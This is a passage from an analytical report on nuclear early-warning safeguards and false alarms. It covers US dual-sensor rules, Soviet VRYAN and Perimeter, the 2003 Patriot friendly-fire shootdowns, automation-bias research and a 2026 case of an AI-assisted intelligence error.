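Her ICBM figures leave much more time than Blair's, mainly because she allows less for briefings and for the launch. Still, the comparison shows why there can be time for the same check in one kind of attack but not in another. Marsh thought a president "with peaceful intentions" would wait for the second sensor anyway. Waiting would give up the option of launching before a submarine missile landed, but the United States could still retaliate with missiles from its own submarines.

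### What the 2011 instruction requires

The clearest public evidence of later American practice is SI 534-16, an instruction that Strategic Command issued in September 2011 and released in redacted form in 2018. Hayes, who analysed it in July 2026, cautions that newer rules may have replaced it but considers its main principles still relevant.

The instruction makes dual phenomenology part of how the command measures its readiness. It defines "warning coverage" as the ability to detect both ICBMs and submarine missiles with infrared sensors and radar. It rates each type of sensor red if it covers less than 25 percent of the threat area, yellow from 25 to just under 75 percent, and green from 75 percent upwards. A green rating can therefore leave up to a quarter of the area without that type of sensor. A real missile from the uncovered part could go unconfirmed, so officers need to know the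 current coverage before they treat a missing detection as evidence of a false alarm.

According to the passages Hayes quotes, a sensor or operator may send command centres a first report of anything that resembles a launch, whether or not a second sensor has detected it. The second sensor affects how much confidence officials place in the warning.

Theatre warning covers short-range missiles aimed at troops in a war zone. The policy of accepting more false reports there to get warnings out faster is called "assured" warning. The term can mislead, because it means that a report will arrive promptly, not that it will be true. The policy tolerates false reports, which may send soldiers to shelters for no reason, because a late report may leave them exposed.

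In peacetime, theatre operators must take a second action to release a missile report. This can be as simple as the same operator pressing the release button again, which helps to prevent accidental releases but gives no new evidence about whether the missile exists. A site commander can drop this step in a crisis, but reports must still meet the release criteria. The central Missile Warning Center also still reviews them after release and can tell users that a report is false.

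The instruction also has a rule for a version of Turner's counting problem. The network sends the same sensor data by two routes, a fast peacetime link and a slower one designed to survive an attack. Software at the receiving centre deletes the duplicate so that nobody mistakes two copies for two events. The second route protects against a broken line but doesn't confirm the observation.

Theatre and strategic warning share satellites and ground stations, and Hayes worries that a mistake in one could spread to the other. He argues that the looser regional networks of the 1980s contained errors better than today's centralised system. The shared equipment makes a common-cause failure possible, but he does not document one that crossed from theatre to strategic warning. He is also sceptical of the instruction's repeated requirement for "unambiguous" strategic information, since real information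 is normally degraded. Brown had similarly written to Carter in 1980 that nobody was likely to make such a large and complex system completely failure-proof.

### China's likely safeguards

China now has the equipment for a two-sensor rule. The US Defense Department reported in 2025 that China has large warning radars and infrared satellites that could support a counterstrike before the first warhead explodes. But Richter and Tom judge in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* that China probably does not require the two kinds of sensor to agree before it retaliates.

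Much of their 2026 argument concerns data fusion, in which software combines measurements from many sensors into a single assessment. Chinese military researchers have published several such designs, and some analysts expect artificial intelligence to distinguish real attacks from false alarms without slowing the response. Fusion can detect an attack from several signals that are each too weak to cross a fixed threshold, and it can keep working after one sensor breaks.

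Combining sensor readings into a single score can hide a disagreement between them. Suppose a program treats a satellite signal as 10,000 times more likely in an attack than otherwise, and the lack of a radar detection as 20 times less likely. The combined likelihood ratio is 10,000 ÷ 20, or 500, which still strongly favours an attack. A two-sensor rule would withhold confirmation because the radar had detected nothing. If the figure of 10,000 is correct, fusion makes better use of the evidence. But if the designers have overlooked a source of false signals, as the Soviet designers did with the sunlight that caused their satellite system's false alarm in 1983, the program will give the satellite far too much weight, and an officer who sees only the final score will not know that the radar detected nothing.

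Richter and Tom acknowledge that fusion does not rule out dual phenomenology, since software could show a separate assessment for each type of sensor alongside the combined one. They say that such separate assessments would be evidence of a two-sensor safeguard, as would signs that the fused result only advises the people making the decision. Procedural safeguards would also be more likely if political leaders discussed false alarms more.

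Their evidence suggests, but does not prove, that China puts speed first. They cite a 2018 review of 904 Chinese-language technical writings on artificial intelligence, which found that the writers worried mainly about missed attacks. They also cite official praise for a Rocket Force research director who had removed security measures that slowed command and control. But in 2021 an expert writing in the Chinese military's newspaper used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation. In 2024 Xi Jinping and President Biden both affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, though that commitment does not establish what evidence those humans will see.

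Richter and Tom do not claim high confidence, and the absence of a published rule is weak evidence that none exists. Engineers writing in technical journals are likely to propose technical solutions, and militaries normally keep their launch procedures secret. The United States released its own instruction only after seven years and a formal request, with many passages blacked out. The Chinese research on fusion is stronger evidence because it shows what some designers want to build, although a published design may never enter service.

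## VRYAN and Perimeter, two Soviet attempts to give machines context

NORAD's checks compared one set of technical data with another, and officers had to judge whether an attack was likely in the first place. In the late 1970s the KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, tried to make that judgment with a computer model called VRYAN, which used political, military and economic data to estimate how tempting an American first strike had become. A few years later the Soviet armed forces introduced Perimeter, a system for passing on launch orders if an attack had destroyed the country's leadership. Its conditions concerned the physical effects of an attack, such as nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, rather than American intentions.

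### A score for the balance of power

The fullest public description of VRYAN is in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The Board read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews with American and British officials, but it knew the model only from intelligence reports. Censors have blacked out parts of the released text.

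VRYAN, a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack", was a computer model. The KGB reportedly told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that it could no longer assess the balance between the two countries without such a model, and began running it in 1979. The database held 40,000 weighted elements, which the software continually re-evaluated. About 200 KGB employees entered new data. The State Planning Committee supplied secret figures on the Soviet budget, labour force, natural resources and currency reserves.

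The Board did not know the individual elements, which reportedly reflected the factors that Soviet analysts thought had been decisive in the Second World War. The model combined them into one number, Soviet power as a percentage of American power.

| Soviet score (United States = 100) | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable safety margin |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The calculated score in 1984 |
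| 40 | The critical threshold |

If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military leadership would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. The threshold was a formal alert criterion for a slow political danger rather than for missiles in flight. Because American power always counted as 100, the score could fall even if Soviet power did not. For example, if American power grew by a third while Soviet power stayed the same, a score of 60 would drop to 45.

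One sentence in the report makes a stronger claim, that the Soviet Union would launch a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks of falling below 40. The words before it are blacked out, so it is unclear who made the claim. The Board found no evidence that the Politburo ever prepared contingency plans based on the model, which was apparently not tied to any military plans. Podvig writes that the Soviet Union had neither the capability nor a plan for a first strike against American strategic forces, which also counts against the claim.

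### Strength and intent

KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority, so they used VRYAN's measure of strength to judge the danger of an attack. There was already good reason to doubt that assumption, because the United States had been the only nuclear power until 1949 and had not attacked the Soviet Union.

VRYAN was in effect an attempt to calculate the prior probability of an attack. But a score of 45 was weak evidence of a planned attack, because the Soviet economy was falling behind for reasons that had little to do with American war plans. If a score that low had a 90 percent chance of appearing while the United States was preparing an attack, and an 80 percent chance otherwise, the likelihood ratio would be 1.125, which would raise a prior probability of 1 percent to about 1.1 percent. An official who saw only that the score was five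 points above the critical threshold would have been far more worried.

The score may still have been a fair measure of Soviet weakness, though that weakness did not mean anyone intended to attack. American simulations that approximated the model suggested that, after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed to meet their wartime objectives.

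### Reports the officers did not believe

In May 1981 the KGB announced an intelligence operation called RYaN, a Russian abbreviation for "nuclear missile attack," to look for signs that the West was preparing to strike. Schaefer, Jones and Fischer introduce translated files on it from the Stasi, East Germany's security service, in *Forecasting Nuclear War*. In February 1983 Moscow sent its London office a list of twenty tasks, including checking the stocks of blood banks and watching the heads of churches and banks. A later catalogue contained 292 indicators, some about activity in the White House parking lot. Others were based on the assumption that NATO would prepare for war as the Soviet bloc would, for example by stockpiling oil and slaughtering cattle.

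Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said that officers abroad had to report alarming information even if they doubted it. Moscow was alarmed by what they sent and demanded more, which he called a "vicious circle."

The order made each report weaker evidence. An officer who sends an alarming report only when he believes it might do so in 60 of 100 months when an attack is being prepared and in 2 of 100 other months. His report would then have a likelihood ratio of 30 and would raise the probability that an attack is being prepared from 1 percent to about 23 percent. If he has to forward everything, the figures might be 95 and 50 in 100. The ratio would then be 1.9, and the probability would rise only to about 2 percent. Analysts in Moscow who forgot the effect of their own order would give his reports the weight they deserved only when he sent just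 the ones he believed.

The catalogue of indicators made this worse. Fischer finds no sign that the KGB or the Stasi ranked or weighted the indicators, and he concludes that they never fully addressed the problem of false positives. In 1986 the Stasi reported that it could cover 226 of the 292. If each of those had a 5 percent chance of appearing in a month when no attack was planned, about eleven would appear in such a month on average. Without knowing the normal number, nobody could tell whether eleven was alarming.

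An unweighted catalogue is hard to reconcile with a model that had 40,000 weighted elements. The catalogue may have been only a guide for officers in the field, while the model relied mostly on economic and military statistics. The model may also have been cruder than the Board's sources believed. The Stasi files mention unresolved software problems, and Markus Wolf, the head of East German foreign intelligence, was sceptical of Soviet plans for using computers. American analysts in 1988 described VRYAN as part of an effort to collect data and analyse it by computer, so the catalogue and the model were probably linked. Outsiders don't know how much field reports could change the score.

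### An exercise that matched the list

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff practised moving from conventional to nuclear war. *The 1983 War Scare* (Jones, 2013) points out that several features of the exercise matched RYaN indicators. Commanders moved to an alternate war headquarters and practised new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, and some participants wore gas masks and chemical suits. Earlier in the same series of exercises, 170 flights had carried 19,000 American troops to Europe under radio silence.

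These four signs all came from one series of exercises, and NATO held such a series every autumn, so together they were one piece of weak evidence. An analyst who treated them as independent could badly overestimate the danger. If each had a likelihood ratio of 3, their combined ratio would be 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 81, which would raise a probability of 1 in 1,000 to about 7.5 percent. The exercises still had some value as evidence because an attacker could use one as cover, and the Board believes that Soviet leaders feared this.

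A better list would have required analysts to compare explanations. In the CIA's *Study in Indications Methodology*, five people familiar with warning problems rated 28 indicators against seven hypotheses, from +2 (strong support) to −2 (strong evidence against). On this scale, a troop airlift in autumn could be rated as evidence of an attack but as stronger evidence of annual training. The RYaN catalogue listed signs of an attack, so a reassuring fact, such as senior officials going on holiday as usual, would at most leave an item unmarked.

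Accounts differ on how much the Able Archer exercise alarmed Moscow. Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, but senior NATO participants later recalled no war scare. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a senior Soviet commander, said he did not remember Able Archer, although he considered the larger exercises around it the most dangerous. No RYaN report from that month is available. By 1987 the monthly reports described NATO's nuclear consultations as taking place "in the context of the exercise," which suggests that analysts had become better at recognising training or had calmed down.

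The American officers running Able Archer did not respond to the Soviet alert. The Board thought they were right but had acted on instinct, because nobody had told them what the changes in Soviet behaviour might mean. If a rule had required the Americans to match each Soviet alert with one of their own, RYaN's watchers would have had more signs to report.

### What the leaders believed

The Board could not determine how much VRYAN influenced the Politburo. The Politburo is said to have received monthly reports based on the model, and the Board suspected that a seemingly scientific number appealed to leaders who had nearly all trained as engineers.

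The leaders' own statements suggest they had more doubt. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the KGB chairman who championed RYaN, told the head of the Stasi that the United States was preparing for war but not willing to start one. "Maybe I am wrong," he added. Two years later, when Andropov led the country, his foreign minister told the Politburo that the Americans would not dare to use nuclear missiles without enough reason.

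American analysts concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict. The Board disagreed, and the CIA (1997) judged that those who thought the Soviet fear was genuine had been closer to the truth. Jones thinks the fear was both real and useful as propaganda.

But the fear, even if real, may not have come from the computer. Nearly all the former Soviet officials in the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* said they had believed the United States was preparing a first strike. One reason was that American missile silos looked poorly protected in satellite photographs, which suggested that the missiles were meant to be fired first. If VRYAN's designers shared this belief and built it into the model, a low score would have seemed to confirm what they had already assumed.

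The Soviet economy kept weakening in the later 1980s, yet the leadership under Mikhail Gorbachev pursued disarmament, which would be odd if the score had been driving policy. Schaefer suggests that the anxieties RYaN increased may have contributed to the shift toward disarmament. RYaN continued into 1989. Vadim Bakatin, the last chairman of the KGB, dismissed it as "window dressing" and said it produced regular reports that no country planned to drop nuclear bombs in the next few days. VRYAN and RYaN probably strengthened an existing false belief between 1981 and 1984, but there is no good evidence that they created it.

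### Perimeter's conditions

Perimeter dealt with a different weakness, the reliance on a few leaders to order a launch. According to the Board, probably no more than three Soviet leaders could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and if they failed to act, the missiles would probably stay in their silos. Soviet planners calculated that new American Pershing II missiles in West Germany would give Moscow about eight minutes' warning. The missiles' actual range of 1,800 kilometres was too short to reach Moscow from there, but Soviet-bloc sources put their range at 2,500 kilometres.

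Perimeter used command missiles, rockets that carried radio equipment to send launch orders directly to the silos. In *The Dead Hand*, Smith (2009) describes the launch of one from Kapustin Yar, a Soviet test range, on 13 November 1984. About forty minutes later, an ICBM left its silo in Kazakhstan. Beudot writes in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* that the system went on duty in 1985, with three officers in a bunker under the Ural Mountains and sensors for ground shock, light and air pressure.

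The following sequence combines Beudot's account with Podvig's. Podvig relies partly on a book by Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet officer who had worked on command systems.

| Step | What has to happen | Who or what does it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A preliminary command gives a reserve command post conditional authority to launch | The national leaders |
| 2 | Nuclear explosions occur on Soviet territory | Sensors detect them |
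| 3 | The post establishes that the leadership and the General Staff's central command post are lost | Equipment can register lost contact, but how the post confirms the loss is unclear |
| 4 | The post issues a launch order | The duty crew, though how much discretion it has is unknown |
| 5 | Command missiles transmit the order and the surviving missiles launch | Automatic, without the usual missile crews |

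Podvig notes that the threshold for the first step was not prohibitively high, since that step was not yet a launch order. A crisis might also prompt preparations before any warning arrived. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* lists activating reserve command centres among the measures Russia can take when a nuclear strike seems possible. A false alarm could therefore have helped activate Perimeter, but the system still could not have launched anything without explosions and the loss of the leadership.

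### Whether the crew had a choice

The best-known disagreement about Perimeter is partly over what "without human intervention" means. Blair wrote that radio stations near Moscow could fire the communications rockets by remote control, and that these rockets could then launch almost the entire Russian missile force without human intervention. Readers have taken this to mean that a machine would decide to retaliate. In a discussion below *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), Podvig replied that individual missiles could indeed launch without the crews who normally control them, but that this had very little to do with an automatic decision. Blair's sentence is compatible with a system in which machines carry out a decision made by officers.

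David Hoffman, the journalist who interviewed Petrov in 1999, also describes a human decision in his 2009 book *The Dead Hand*. In his account, Soviet officials considered a fully automatic system and rejected it in favour of one with a small crew in a deep bunker. Yarynich was an important source for both Hoffman and Podvig, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had relied on separate sources.

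A Communist Party document from 1985 provides better evidence. In it, Oleg Belyakov, who headed the department responsible for the arms industry, complained that a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory system had not received enough attention. Under the proposal, leaders would have activated the system in a crisis and told the adversary about it. Belyakov would hardly have complained if Perimeter, which was already entering service, had been fully automated. Podvig concludes that the idea lacked support among the leaders and that the command system never operated this way.

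A crew in the bunker is a safeguard only if it is allowed to act on its doubts. If the officers were instructed to launch once the conditions were met, they would have added little beyond a check that the equipment was working. If they could weigh the whole situation, they might have noticed that there had been only one explosion, or that the last news before contact failed had been calm.

### What an explosion proves

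A nuclear explosion on the country's own territory is far stronger evidence of an attack than a satellite's report of a launch. Sunlight on clouds can look like a launch to a satellite, but it cannot shake the ground. Comparing readings from sensors for different physical effects also helps rule out earthquakes, which produce no flash, and lightning, which produces no large seismic shock.

Some events other than an attack could still trigger all of them. The meteor that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 produced a brilliant flash, a damaging pressure wave and a seismic signal. An accident with one of the country's own warheads could also cause a real nuclear explosion. Designers could guard against both by requiring several explosions far apart, but the system would then miss an attack that killed the leaders with a single warhead. The leaders themselves might not have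 retaliated after a single explosion, but it is not publicly known whether the reserve post would have had to hold back too.

The loss of contact is much weaker evidence. Explosions can cut cables and disrupt radio while the leaders survive, so one cause can satisfy two of Perimeter's conditions. Suppose there is an even chance that the leaders are dead after explosions near Moscow. Suppose also that contact is certain to fail if they are dead and has a one in three chance of failing if they are alive. Losing contact then has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the chance that they are dead from 50 to 75 percent. A crew that launched would have a one in four chance of overriding living leaders, who might have decided to wait.

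None of the sensors could identify the attacker either. A flash over Moscow looks much the same whether the missile came from the United States, China or, by mistake, a Soviet submarine. Somebody would have to know who had attacked from other sources, or assume it in advance when choosing the targets.

### The four cues and the price of waiting

VRYAN and Perimeter put different parts of the evidence into formal conditions.

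| Cue | VRYAN | Perimeter |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic sense of an attack | Inferred from relative strength | Left to the leaders who activate the system |
| Agreement between sensors | Lost when the elements are combined into one score | Several physical effects, plus loss of contact |
| The system's record | No past nuclear attack to test it against | Tests of the equipment, but no real use |
| Expected confirmation | No specific event that had to follow | Explosions on Soviet territory |

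The last row shows the most important difference. If Perimeter's crew expected explosions and none came, the warning was false and nothing would launch. A low VRYAN score did not predict any event by a particular date, so another peaceful month could not prove it wrong, and analysts could always conclude that the United States had not attacked yet.

Waiting for explosions, as Perimeter did, would also have meant losing much of the country's arsenal. Podvig cites a Soviet document that assumed only about 15 percent of mobile missile launchers would survive an attack, but that those survivors could destroy 80 targets in the United States. That was enough for planners who wanted only to guarantee retaliation, but even 1,500 surviving warheads were too few for planners with the larger wartime objectives that the Board described. Whether a government can wait for an explosion therefore depends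 largely on which of these aims it has.

Perimeter could also make waiting easier for leaders who received an uncertain warning. If they trusted that somebody would retaliate after their deaths, they had less reason to launch before the first warhead landed. This benefit depended on the leaders' confidence in the system, whether or not it would have worked.

Little is known about Perimeter's present state. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger* notes that few details are public and compares Perimeter with a former American system of communications rockets, which also needed a human decision before use. Podvig wrote in February 2025 that Russian procedures may have changed since Soviet times. Russia's published 2020 nuclear doctrine allows the use of nuclear weapons on "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are on their way, and a 2024 revision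 extends this to a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons. Both versions allow Russia to launch before an explosion. Podvig thinks the wording may be meant partly to keep an attacker uncertain, and that Russia probably still plans to wait for an explosion, because Soviet planners' reasons for waiting have not changed.

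## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the 2003 Iraq war, American crews operating conventionally armed Patriot air-defence missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen, after their equipment reported enemy missiles. The crews had the authority to hold fire, whereas outsiders do not know whether Perimeter's duty crew could act on its doubts. Investigators of the shootdowns had evidence that is missing for most nuclear false alarms, including witness statements and one aircraft's data recorder.

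### How a Patriot battery identified a target

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several missile launchers. The radar follows each object as a "track", and a computer compares the track with programmed criteria for different threats. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises a British board of inquiry, these criteria included the object's flight profile and whether it answered an identification signal.

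That signal is part of a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). The battery transmits a coded question, and a working transponder on a friendly aircraft replies automatically. The question can be encrypted (Mode 4) or unencrypted (Mode 1). Neither an enemy missile nor a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder will reply.

The batteries' main job in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Defense Department, notes that the batteries had no assigned role against aircraft. But they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions.

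Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes two ways of running the system. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Operators can also abort a missile in flight.

One of the contractor's engineers told him that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly and mistakes are more likely. Hawley's early studies supported the view that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and the Army's first guidance told units not to use it. But in the 1991 Gulf War crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, because people could not carry out every step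 of a ballistic missile engagement in time. Hawley believes the Army came out of the war too confident in automatic mode.

### The Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base at Ali Al Salem in Kuwait. As it began its descent, its flight profile met a Patriot battery's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the Patriot crew's display marked it as a missile coming straight at them. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The Patriot missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

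The crew had followed the rules. US Central Command concluded that they had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Its officials blamed the misidentification on the aircraft's transponder. The British inquiry agreed that the transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. But it also criticised the criteria, which were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. It thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.

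These findings suggest different fixes. Better transponders would make a missing reply a more reliable sign of an enemy, while narrower criteria for identifying threats would mean that fewer friendly aircraft depended on a transponder for their safety.

### The F/A-18

Commanders responded to the loss of the Tornado by having batteries put their launchers on standby. The batteries stayed in automatic mode, but the system could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. According to Hawley, commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before the system engaged a target.

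In early April, a Patriot radar reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, who oversaw several batteries, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only wanted to prepare to fire, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired and its missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* identifies the pilot who was killed as Lieutenant Nathan White.

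Hawley thinks the director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. In June 1980, Strategic Air Command could start its bombers' engines without committing to an attack. The Patriot battalion had no such intermediate step, because the order to get ready also removed the last barrier to firing.

The Defense Science Board instead says that in this case the system classified an aircraft as a ballistic missile, though it cautions that the data are often too thin to establish exact causes. If Hawley is right, a better transponder would not have exposed the error, because the false track did not correspond to any aircraft that could reply. A second radar might have exposed it, unless the same interference affected that radar too.

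### What the crews could have known

The most important contextual cue was the number of friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to 1. With about 60 batteries in the field, there were millions of occasions when a battery might have observed a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error could kill somebody.

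This ratio affects the prior probability that a track is hostile. Suppose that enemy missiles never answer an IFF question, that friendly aircraft fail to answer 1 time in 20, and that a missile-like flight profile is 100 times as common among missiles as among aircraft. If the two signs are independent, their combined likelihood ratio is 20 × 100, or 2,000.

| Setting | Friendly aircraft per enemy missile | Odds that the track is a missile | Probability |
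|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | 4,000 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| Heavy missile attack | 1 | 2,000 to 1 | 99.95% |

With these invented figures, criteria that would almost always be right in a heavy missile attack would be wrong two times in three over Iraq. The real system did better: Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among eleven engagements, or 18 percent, although only about one coalition flight in 20,000 ended in a shootdown. The computer labeled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile, and that label was probably less reliable than the system as a whole, because all nine enemy missiles were ballistic.

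The missing IFF reply was weaker evidence than it seemed. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. The battery that shot down the Tornado had no Mode 1 codes loaded, so it could not use that unencrypted mode as a backup. The lack of a reply was also one of the criteria for classifying a track as a missile, so if the crew took it as confirmation of the missile symbol on their display, they counted the effect of one broken transponder twice.

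The Tornado's route was another cue, since it was following the published procedures for speed and height on a return to Ali Al Salem. However, those procedures did not account for the locations of the Patriot batteries. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for aircraft. A computer could easily check whether an aircraft was in a corridor, but an enemy who discovered the corridor could send a missile along it.

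The crew also lacked information that other units had. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The British inquiry called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery worked on its own, not that it fired without a human decision. It judged that a crew with a wider view of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

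### Why nobody stopped the engagements

The simplest check would have been to wait. According to the British inquiry, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the Patriot crew had delayed firing, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. But if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, the crew could have died while waiting. Instructors had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had concentrated on generic threats, not on Iraqi weapons or on recognising false alarms.

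The display's symbol showed the crew the computer's conclusion, which made that conclusion harder to doubt. To question it, they would have needed to know how broad the criteria were. The Defense Science Board found Patriot's displays, software and operating rules poorly suited to conditions in Iraq. Hawley's main complaint is that automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing and gives operators few chances to influence an engagement as it develops.

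After the shootdowns, the general in command at Fort Bliss, the home of Army air defence, asked how crews could be vigilant for one minute of panic after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom". Hawley argues that supervising an automated system is a different job from controlling one by hand, and that the Army had not prepared its crews to supervise. Supervisors get less practice at judging targets than operators who make every decision themselves. They mostly watch the computer make correct decisions, and may have only a minute to act the first time they need to overrule it.

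An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it judged that there had been enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley considers this unfair and an example of hindsight bias. Even if the board was right about the evidence, the director may not have had time to find and understand it.

Hawley had urged the Army in 1992 to be cautious with automatic mode, so he had a reason to blame it. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also found that crews had been trained to trust the system. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how flawed software development contributes to military accidents, includes the Patriot shootdowns among its four cases. It also describes a 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John McCain and an oil tanker, which the Navy first blamed on the crew before later investigations found problems with the navigation software.

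The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, but that could make Patriot less effective against ballistic missiles. The board judged that Patriot had intercepted at least eight of the nine ballistic missiles and probably the ninth, and none of them did any damage. Hawley himself thinks such engagements are too fast for people to control directly. If crews waited long enough before firing at every target to have saved the Tornado, a ballistic missile could get through.

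These errors have continued. In December 2024, a US Navy ship shot down an American Super Hornet over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a missile fired by Yemen's Houthi movement, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*.

### Automation bias in experiments

Automation bias leads to errors of commission, in which people act on a machine's false output despite evidence against it, and errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem because the machine did not report it. Firing on the Tornado resembles an error of commission, but the crew had little contrary evidence, so bias only partly explains it.

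Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, warned that users of nuclear warning systems might surrender their judgement to the machine in a crisis. They added that programs built on fixed rules often perform poorly in unfamiliar situations. Operators also most need to be sceptical in those situations.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, measured both kinds of error. Students did a simulated flying task with gauges that were always correct, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed about 41 percent of the events it failed to report, while students without it missed 3 percent of the same events. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed the recommendation about 65 percent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

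*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) tested how well 9,000 adults in nine countries could identify aircraft, some of them with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among people with a little knowledge of AI and levelled off among those with the most. This suggests that a short introduction to AI could make users trust it too much. But the participants were members of the public, and no lives depended on their answers.

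In a newer trial, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan advice from a language model on six medical cases. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training. Those who received correct advice scored about 85 percent for their diagnoses. Those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored about 73 percent, although they were free to ignore it. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so it could not show whether the training reduced the bias, but the training did not eliminate it.

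Petrov had spent weeks debugging the Soviet warning computer, which fits the idea that deep knowledge of a system protects against automation bias, but one case is very little evidence.

### The Chinese ship

The Patriot crews had about a minute to find an error. In the spring of 2026, American officials nearly acted on a false report even though they had time to plan an operation.

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN story, revealed that an intelligence report circulated across the US military during the war with Iran, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, a summary of CNN's story, adds that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military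 aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely. They discovered that an analyst had written it with the help of an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo.

The analyst had asked the chatbot about information from the ship's manifest, and the chatbot combined public sources with secret signals intelligence. The analyst then used AI again to write up the findings as a standard intelligence report. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* points out that military decision-makers are used to treating such documents as reliable. The format may have hidden the fact that the central claim came from a chatbot, which was the best reason to doubt it.

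Keating (2026) notes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that CNN did not report exactly how the analyst used AI to reach the false conclusion or how officials discovered the error. It is therefore unclear whether the analyst tried to verify the answer, and whether a required review caught the mistake or somebody happened to ask the right question. CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Its account relies on unnamed sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions.

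Keating calls the incident an apparent textbook case of automation bias, but a careless analyst could have made a similar mistake without AI. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told him that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident and harder to see the source. According to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian account of the story, one of CNN's sources said the error was not isolated, and several said young analysts were especially likely to trust these tools, but none gave an error rate.

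Somebody eventually examined the report, apparently in time to prevent the boarding. By then the analyst, the officials who received the report and the people who planned the operation had all handled it, and any of them could have asked what the claim was based on. People were involved at every stage, but that did not ensure that anyone made this plausibility check before the aircraft took off.

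## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In the case of the Chinese ship, people eventually caught a chatbot's mistake. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, could also check a warning by reading it together with its context and judging whether the attack was real.

Published tests provide little evidence of how well current models would recognize false nuclear warnings. Most of them measure which actions a model chooses in a crisis, such as making a threat or launching a strike. A model that acts with restraint can still judge warnings poorly, because it might not strike even when it mistakes a false warning for a real attack.

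Some former officials want AI to help with this less-tested task. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a podcast interview, Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear arms control at the US State Department, calls it "profoundly wrong" to keep AI out of nuclear command and control altogether. He expects AI to be very useful for early warning, but wants the president to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, says faster detection might give a president more time, but AI could also fail in new ways.

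### Choosing from five options

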